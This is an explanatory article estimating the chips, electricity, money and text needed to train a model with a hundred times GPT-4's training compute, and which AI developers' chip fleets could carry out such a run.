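# Could a government or a large technology company train a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4?

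## What does "a hundred times GPT-4" mean, and has anyone done it?

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that reads and writes text, released by OpenAI in March 2023. OpenAI never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 2.1e25 (2.1 × 10²⁵) FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. A training run a hundred times as large would take about 2.1e27 FLOP. As of December 2026, no company or government has reported one. The largest estimate for any model is about 9.4e26 FLOP, some 45 times GPT-4, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That estimate was published by Our World in Data, using Epoch's database.

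Whether another organization could carry out such a run depends on its access to chips, electricity, money, text and people. These needs follow from how developers build language models.

### From text to model

A language model consists almost entirely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Developers start with random values. They split a huge body of text into tokens, pieces that are often only part of a word, and run it through the model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This first stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months.

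Developers track a model's progress in training by its loss, a number that falls as its predictions improve. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that as parameters, data and computation grow, the loss falls along a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Developers can therefore train small models, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a far larger one. Returns diminish, because each further one per cent cut in the loss requires multiplying the computation by about the same factor.

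A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does little else reliably. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and the parameters move towards whatever earned the reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists what models pick up here: solving science problems, writing code, behaving as a helpful and honest assistant. (Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

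Both stages run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large run uses tens of thousands of them linked together.

### The rule C = 6ND

The total number of FLOP that go into training one model is its training compute. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change then takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4 FLOP.

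Llama 3.1-405B is a good check because Meta published both its parameter count, 405 billion, and the number of tokens it was trained on, 15.6 trillion. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8e25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list.

The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model also has to write out all its attempts, which takes additional FLOP. And for many recent models N is smaller than the advertised size, because they use a design called a mixture of experts. Each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active ones count towards N. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's design, but participants in a forum discussion of *my picture of the present in ai* take it to have had about one active parameter in eight, compared with roughly one in thirty for the Chinese model Kimi K2. By moving from the first ratio to the second, a developer can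 give a model almost four times as many total parameters with no more computation per token.

### Two readings of the phrase

"A hundred times the size of GPT-4" can mean a hundred times the computation or a model a hundred times as large, and the two are very different.

On the first reading, the training compute grows a hundredfold, to 2.1e27 FLOP. DeepMind researchers found in the 2022 Chinchilla paper that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the lowest loss by raising parameters and training tokens in about equal proportion. A hundred times the compute therefore means only about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. At Llama 3.1-405B's ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 2.1e27 FLOP would train a model with about 3 trillion active parameters on about 116 trillion tokens.

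On the second reading, the number of parameters (N in the formula) grows a hundredfold. If the training text (D) grows by the same factor, compute rises by a factor of 10,000, to 2.1e29 FLOP. That is more than 200 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At Llama's ratio of tokens to parameters, as before, the model would need over a quadrillion tokens.

Developers don't have to increase the training text in proportion to model size, and they probably won't when text runs short. In *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes outside estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, compares a 2026 model with one 24 times larger that he expects in 2028. If the text grew in proportion, compute would rise by a factor of 24 squared, or 576. He expects it to rise only about fifteenfold, leaving the later model with several times less data than it could use. So the figure of 2.1e29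 is the compute needed for a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4 if its training text also grew a hundredfold, and nobody seems to be planning such a model.

From here on, "the hundredfold run" means the first reading, 2.1e27 FLOP, unless the text says otherwise.

### Why size and ability have come apart

FLOP measure how much computation a training run uses, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount. If a new training method reaches a given loss with a third of the computation, a 1e26 FLOP run using it matches a 3e26 FLOP run using the old method. Researchers would say the new run has an effective compute of 3e26 FLOP.

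Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 1e25 FLOP. A team that has only trained small models may therefore misjudge which methods are worth using in large runs.

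Somebody has almost certainly passed a hundred times GPT-4 in effective compute already. GPT-6 Astra is at 45 times GPT-4 in raw FLOP, so it passes a hundred in effective compute if efficiency has improved by more than a factor of 2.2 since March 2023. Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that the methods that arrived in 2026 by themselves improved efficiency by about a factor of 3.

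Reinforcement learning has weakened the link further. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their successive models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the values. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, and o3 is barely lower at 0.902. Yet on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4o gets 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also share one loss, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

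These comparisons are more reliable within a company than between companies. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that each company measures loss on its own text and that the test scores come from different set-ups.

Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Improvement in test scores did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

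GPT-6 Astra was trained with a record amount of computation, but it did not clearly outperform other models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a general index at launch, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It led narrowly on Epoch's index, where Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra was also more efficient than Sol on coding tasks, using about a third as many tokens.

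According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes from this that a developer might in future stay at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models of the day, without ever putting more than 1e26 FLOP into a single run. If he is right, a government could get a frontier model without paying for a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's. He adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, machine-written training data and reinforcement learning all use it. A developer may therefore still need a great many chips even if its final training run is modest.

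Developers with the same amount of computation can therefore end up with models of quite different quality. Some of the difference comes from tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and documents do not fully convey. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell.

### The largest runs so far

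According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that it used 4.6e26 FLOP, or 22 times as much as GPT-4. Astra's estimate, nineteen months later, is about double that.

This is slow by historical standards. Our World in Data finds that the computation behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Had the largest runs kept that pace after GPT-4, the hundredfold run would have come in the spring of 2026. The comparison is rough, because the trend describes notable models in general and GPT-4 may have stood above the line when it appeared. Still, between GPT-4 and Astra the record grew only about threefold a year. (Why the companies with the most machines have not gone further is a matter for a later section.)

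Anthropic's models may have used much less computation. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that people overestimate the computation behind them. He said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. That is under five times GPT-4. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by McCandlish.

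Nesov observes that the word "most" is compatible with larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 as well. McCandlish was also speaking for only one company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He was also making a point about policy, since laws such as California's SB 53 use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 1e25.

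| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Times GPT-4 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 1 | Epoch AI, from chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 1e26 | under 5 | McCandlish, reported by IT之家 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6e26 | 22 | Epoch AI, from hardware, training time and company statements |
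| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4e26 | 45 | Our World in Data, from Epoch's estimate |
| The hundredfold run | 2.1e27 | 100 | by definition |
| A hundred times the parameters, text in step | 2.1e29 | 10,000 | C = 6ND |

### How far to trust the estimates

Companies rarely publish training compute, so outsiders estimate it. If they know the number of parameters and training tokens, they use the formula above. If they know the hardware, they multiply together the number of chips, each chip's rated speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that the run achieved. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, said Astra's pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. Outsiders can't calculate the total compute from this chip count without also knowing the run's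 length and utilisation.

When even a model's hardware is unknown, Epoch has estimated its training compute from its test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In the largest error it lists, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which had used 1.0e24. The method assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable. That relationship has weakened, so the method has become less useful, and Epoch declined to apply it to o1 and similar models.

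The gap between Astra's estimate and the hundredfold run is also a factor of 2.2. In its main database, Epoch AI labels records "Confident" if they are accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30. Even a "Confident" figure of 9.4e26 would be compatible with a true value of 2.8e27, which is more than a hundred times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch marks that GPT-4 estimate as low-precision too. If GPT-4 took half as much compute as estimated, Astra is already at about 90 times GPT-4.

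Two training runs with the same FLOP count can differ severalfold in the machine time they need, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. Chips have usually done 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Nesov notes that the ratio is 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips. Published FLOP totals often omit the number format.

Nesov's revisions show how uncertain outside estimates are. He had guessed 3e26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, and after McCandlish's statement he considered a figure four times lower. For the next, larger Anthropic model, he had expected 6e27, nearly three times the hundredfold run. He now expects about 1.5e27, which would fall short of it. Part of that change is a switch from the 8-bit to the 16-bit format.

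About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI counts as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models. Models that a company has never revealed are not in the count. Epoch thought in 2025 that the largest models of any period would probably be public knowledge. That is sensible as a long-run rule, but companies can take time to disclose a model. In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had stronger models in house than any they had released.

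An unreported hundredfold run is therefore possible. There is some evidence against it for two of the most likely candidates, OpenAI and Anthropic, at least up to the autumn of 2026. OpenAI described Astra in September as its largest training project to date. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Neither statement covers Google, xAI or Meta, which share the top of Epoch's list with OpenAI.

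## How many chips, how much power, money and text would it take?

The hundredfold training run would need about 614,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days. The H100 dates from 2022, but analysts still use it as the unit for counting AI computing power. With Rubin, the Nvidia generation that reached customers in 2026, 35,000 chips might do the same work in the same time.

### One example, worked through

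The number of chips follows from a short formula:

chips = FLOP ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds)

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for years the standard format for training. Real runs fall well short of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A utilisation of 40% is reasonable for a well-run cluster (Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1-405B). A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip gets through

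989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

and 2.1e27 divided by that is about 614,000.

An H100 draws 700 watts. Adding its share of the power used by the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles this, to 1.4 kilowatts. The whole cluster needs about 0.86 gigawatts, a little less than a large nuclear reactor produces.

The run would take 1.47 billion chip-hours, which would cost $2.9 billion at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Rent normally includes electricity. The run would use about 2 terawatt-hours, worth roughly $100 million at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, which is a small part of the total cost. That much power may still be hard to get.

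The $2.9 billion pays for the final run only. Experiments, failed starts and salaries come on top.

### What moves the answer

| Change to the example | H100s | Power (GW) | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 614,000 | 0.86 | $2.9 billion |
| 30 days instead of 100 | 2,050,000 | 2.9 | $2.9 billion |
| 8.6 months instead of 100 days | 235,000 | 0.33 | $2.9 billion |
| 30% utilisation | 819,000 | 1.15 | $3.9 billion |
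| 50% utilisation | 492,000 | 0.69 | $2.4 billion |
| 8-bit numbers | 307,000 | 0.43 | $1.5 billion |

A longer run needs fewer chips and less power at any moment, but the same number of chip-hours, so the rent doesn't change. Utilisation affects the number of chips, the power and the rent, and it depends largely on the engineers' skill. A team that gets 50% would spend $1.6 billion less than one that gets 30%.

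The count in the 8-bit row is slightly too low. Developers usually keep the most sensitive steps of training in 16-bit or higher precision, so using 8-bit for the rest would not quite halve the count.

Number format matters much more on newer chips. NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, four times the H100's speed, and at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, nearly nine times the H100's. At 40% utilisation over 100 days, as before, the hundredfold run needs 152,000 Rubins in 16-bit arithmetic or 35,000 in 8-bit. NVIDIA also lists a 4-bit training format twice as fast as 8-bit, which would halve the 8-bit count if training stayed stable at that precision.

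NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubins into a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each. The 8-bit run would then draw about 87 megawatts, a tenth of the H100 figure. This estimate is probably near the favourable end because it assumes a site built to NVIDIA's own power-management design. The 40% utilisation may be favourable too, since a faster chip is harder to keep supplied with data. At 20%, the run would need 69,000 Rubins and 174 megawatts, still far below the H100 example. NVIDIA and Noetra are working on a national cluster in Japan with 27,500 Rubins, which could finish the run in about 126 days at 40% utilisation.

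### Renting for one run, or buying the cluster

Two dollars an hour was a fair price for renting an H100 in 2025, but it is too low now. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the price of a one-year H100 contract as $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the typical one-year price then rose from $1.70 that October to $2.35 in March 2026.

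The rental price has gone up since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At those prices, the 16-bit run on H100s would cost $4.0 billion or $5.2 billion.

Newer chips don't necessarily make the run cheaper. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. But it rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), about four times the H100's October price. A 16-bit run on B300s would cost roughly $6.3 billion. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still be the best value for training, while the newest systems are in demand for serving large models to users.

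These prices are uncertain. For the B200, a close relative of the B300, EconoTimes gives $9.52 an hour, while SemiAnalysis' own index put it at $3.68 in April. Rents rose in between, but the indexes probably also measure different parts of the market. There is no comparable rental price for Rubin. If it rented for $15 an hour, well above the B300's price, the 8-bit run would cost $1.25 billion and the 16-bit run $5.5 billion.

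All of this assumes that somebody will rent out hundreds of thousands of chips for 100 days, which nobody would have done in early 2026. SemiAnalysis found that hourly rentals of every type of chip were sold out, and half the providers it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s. Most clusters of 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 Blackwell chips, go to AI companies on contracts of four or five years.

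A customer who rents the H100 cluster for four years at $2 an hour per chip commits to paying $43 billion, but the training run takes only 100 of the 1,461 days. The customer can use the remaining 1,361 days to train other models, run experiments or serve users. It can also sublet the cluster, which SemiAnalysis has heard of some renters doing.

Buying chips rather than renting them looks better than it used to. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that a cloud company renting out B200s at about $8.92 an hour earns back its investment in the chip in around nine months. If the chips are rented round the clock, that implies a cost of roughly $59,000 each. Renting one for 100 days at that rate would cost more than a third of the purchase price. Buying the roughly 243,000 Blackwell chips needed for a 16-bit run would cost about $14 billion, before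 land, buildings and a grid connection.

A company also has to earn the money back. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while the prices of AI tokens fell. A developer that rents chips and sells tokens therefore has to sell more tokens to cover the cost of the same training run. A government that wants a model for its own use has less reason to care whether token sales cover that cost.

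### How long can a run usefully last?

If the total rent for a training run is the same however long it lasts, a buyer with few chips could train for longer. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but it also ties the run to older chips and older algorithms. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* treats the choice of starting date as a balance between the two. If technology improves at a steady rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

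L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time available, and the second is the penalty for starting with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Past that point, starting a month earlier loses more computation to older technology than the extra month adds.

Epoch AI currently estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year. As continuous rates, these are 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40. One divided by 1.40 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because algorithmic progress could be anywhere between twofold and sixfold a year.

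Nearly all of the limit on the length of a training run comes from improvements in algorithms. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique posted on LessWrong, puts the limit at 42.6 months in the model's most basic form, where better hardware is the only reason to wait. For an organization with a machine it can't replace, such as a public supercomputer, better algorithms are the only reason to wait, and the same formula gives about 11 months.

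The limit on training time is economic rather than physical, and it matters most for companies racing each other. A government with no rival to beat could train for two years, but it would finish with methods two years old. If methods improve threefold a year, its effective compute would be a ninth of what the newest methods would give on the same hardware. The model behind this limit also assumes that a developer fixes its methods at the start, whereas Epoch AI itself thinks engineers can add new chips partway through.

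Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 across 38 leading language models. At that pace, it would reach the limit around May 2027. After that, larger runs will need more or better chips.

### Is there enough text?

The rule C = 6ND also gives the amount of text. At the Chinchilla paper's best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the hundredfold run would train a model with 4.2 trillion parameters on 84 trillion tokens, more than five times what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. If a third of the FLOP went to reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, the text needed would fall only to 68 trillion tokens, because it is proportional to the square root of the pretraining compute.

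*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much public text exists. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that is junk or duplication. Villalobos and colleagues judge that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10 and 40% of web text without harming the model. They then multiply the remainder by up to five, because developers can usefully train a model on the same text several times. Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, therefore includes repeated text. Without the repetition, 10 to 40% of their central estimate for the web is only about 50 to 200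 trillion tokens.

Even so, there is enough public text to supply the 84 trillion tokens. By this estimate, it could support a run of 5e28 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio, which is 24 times the compute of the hundredfold run. In 2022 the same team estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that they would run out by 2024. It revised its view after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than hand-picked collections and that repeating data does little harm.

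A newcomer may not have access to the whole indexed web, however. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 13 to 52 trillion are usable after filtering. Reaching 84 trillion would take between 1.6 and 6.5 passes through the usable text. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that repeating text and adding computer code can make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text. Four passes are therefore probably fine, but six would start to waste computation.

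Model design can substantially increase the amount of text needed. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Mixture-of-experts models also need more text per active parameter than dense models. Experiments suggest they need about three times as much when one in eight parameters is active, and six times as much when one in thirty is active.

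| Design | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, Chinchilla ratio | 4.2 trillion | 84 trillion |
| All parameters active, Llama 3.1-405B's ratio | 3.0 trillion | 116 trillion |
| One parameter in eight active, three times Llama's ratio | 1.7 trillion | 200 trillion |
| One parameter in thirty active, six times Llama's ratio | 1.2 trillion | 285 trillion |

The last design would use nearly all of the effective stock of text. A developer without enough text can choose a less sparse model, or keep the amount of text fixed and add parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding parameters can substitute for up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off, though the resulting model is expensive to run.

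Models can also write their own training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 45 trillion tokens a year. A model with 400 billion active parameters could write 84 trillion tokens using about 3% of the FLOP in the hundredfold run, although chips work less efficiently when generating text. Such text works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, quality is the difficulty, because models trained repeatedly on model output can start to write repetitively and less like people. Mixing in human text reduces this problem.

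Private text is plentiful too. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but privacy law and divided ownership make most of it unavailable. Paying people to write new text is impractical at this scale, since ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

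### The requirement in one table

The figures below assume 40% utilisation. Rental costs cover only the final training run, at $2 an hour for the H100 and an assumed $15 for Rubin.

| | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for 100 days | 614,000 | 307,000 | 152,000 | 35,000 |
| Chips for 8.6 months | 235,000 | 117,000 | 58,000 | 13,000 |
| Power for 100 days | 860 MW | 430 MW | 380 MW | 87 MW |
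| Power for 8.6 months | 330 MW | 160 MW | 145 MW | 33 MW |
| Chip-hours | 1.47 billion | 740 million | 365 million | 83 million |
| Rent | $2.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Text, in tokens | 84 trillion or more | 84 trillion or more | 84 trillion or more | 84 trillion or more |

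## Which companies have the machines, and why has none reported such a run?

At the end of 2025, five AI developers had enough chips for the hundredfold run, although the smallest of them, SpaceXAI, would have needed every chip it had for 100 days. All five have probably added many more chips since. A chip shortage explains why nobody did the run in 2024, but in late 2026 the better explanations are the other uses companies have for the same chips.

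### Five fleets

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Most AI chips of 2025 had the same ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed as the H100, so the count is roughly the same for either format.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chip fleets of five of the largest developers, including chips used for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The last two columns below compare each fleet with the 614,000 H100s that the run needs for 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic and the 307,000 it needs in 8-bit.

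| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share needed, 16-bit | Share needed, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 35% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 39% | 19% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 52% | 26% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 62% | 31% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 100% | 50% |

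Because the run lasts 100 days, each percentage is also the number of days the run would take on the company's whole fleet. OpenAI, for example, could have done it in 35 days in 16-bit arithmetic if it had stopped everything else.

The OpenAI estimate is among the firmest. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates from this that it had 1.74 million chips. Epoch inferred the likely mix of chip models from Nvidia's sales in each year, then used the power each model draws to calculate how many chips fit into the capacity OpenAI added that year. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the rental prices of the time, which gave 1.64 million chips.

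The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate may be biased, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest a smaller fleet. But Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch presumes that Anthropic was the main or only user. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

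Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they also use their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many out. Epoch thinks Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and that its AI lab, DeepMind, used between a third and two thirds of them. If Google's management wanted the run badly enough, it could use chips beyond DeepMind's 1.58 million. The run would need 18% of Google's total.

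Fleets were far smaller in earlier years. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. A training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have occupied the whole 2023 fleet for 20 months, or the whole 2024 fleet for five months. A model released in the first half of 2025 had to train largely on the chips available in 2024, so no model from that period could reasonably have been a hundred times the size of GPT-4.

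The numbers for 2026 are forecasts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. It also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so Epoch expected the two companies' computing power to grow about fourfold again. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough to do the run in nine days using all of them, or in 100 days using 9%.

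The supply of new chips fits that forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months.

### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and OpenAI reportedly does so mostly on long contracts. DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that own huge amounts of hardware.

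The run would be cheaper for a company that owns its chips. DeepMind mostly uses chips that Google designed, and it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch roughly estimates that an H100-equivalent costs DeepMind less than $1 an hour. At that rate, the 1.47 billion chip-hours of the hundredfold run would cost less than $1.5 billion, compared with $2.9 billion for a tenant paying $2 an hour. A tenant on a long contract pays for its chips whether or not it trains anything on them, so to do the run it would mainly have to give up other work that the chips could have done.

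The largest owners outside the five labs are candidates too. Epoch estimates that the five together used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. It does not know how much Microsoft and Amazon keep for their own models. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 920,000 H100s, but Anthropic probably used more than half of them. An owner that has promised its chips to customers can't easily take them back for 100 days.

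### A fleet is not a cluster

A company's chips are usually spread across many sites, but a training run works best at one. The chips must combine their results after each batch of text before starting the next, and connections between distant sites are slower than those within a site. Developers can split a run between sites, but they lose efficiency. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* named xAI's Colossus in Memphis as probably the only single data centre then large enough for a run of 1e27 FLOP, about half the computation the hundredfold run would need.

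Other sites caught up within months. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated in December that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a hundred such runs would take a little over four months. Lee expected Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, to be more than twice as fast as the Atlanta site by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027.

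| Site | Capacity | Time for the hundredfold run, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | about 300,000 H100-equivalents | 205 days |
| Project Rainier, Indiana, end of 2025 | about 470,000 H100-equivalents | 131 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta, end of 2025 | 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month | 132 days |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, planned | about 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 44 days |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, forecast for end of 2027 | over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month | under 14 days |

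The times for Colossus and Project Rainier assume 40% utilisation. All of the times are optimistic for a single run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's, because one fault can stop every chip on the site. When a site does many GPT-4-sized runs at once on separate groups of chips, a fault in one group leaves the others running. Even so, the Atlanta and Indiana sites could each have done the larger run in less than five months, well inside the nine-month limit on useful training time.

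### The money going in

The four largest builders of data centres can easily afford the run. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or up to $740 billion in total. At $2 a chip-hour, the run would cost $2.9 billion. Alphabet would spend that much in a little over five days if its capital spending for the year reached $205 billion.

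That money pays for land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and most of it is not for training. Companies will use many of the chips to serve cloud customers, recommend videos or place advertisements, and a company's own AI lab has to compete with all of these uses.

The leading labs' fleets can't keep quadrupling every year for long either. Epoch notes that the labs have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If the two largest labs began with a fifth of the world's computing power, and theirs grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, and worldwide spending on AI equipment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. The chips for a run of 2.1e27 FLOP, a hundred times GPT-4's, already exist, but this limit is a problem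 for runs ten or a hundred times larger than that.

### The chips are busy

A chip can't serve users while it is training a model. OpenAI has about a billion users, and in 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between serving them and research. That left about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of the year. The hundredfold run would have used 70% of that for 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic, or 35% in 8-bit.

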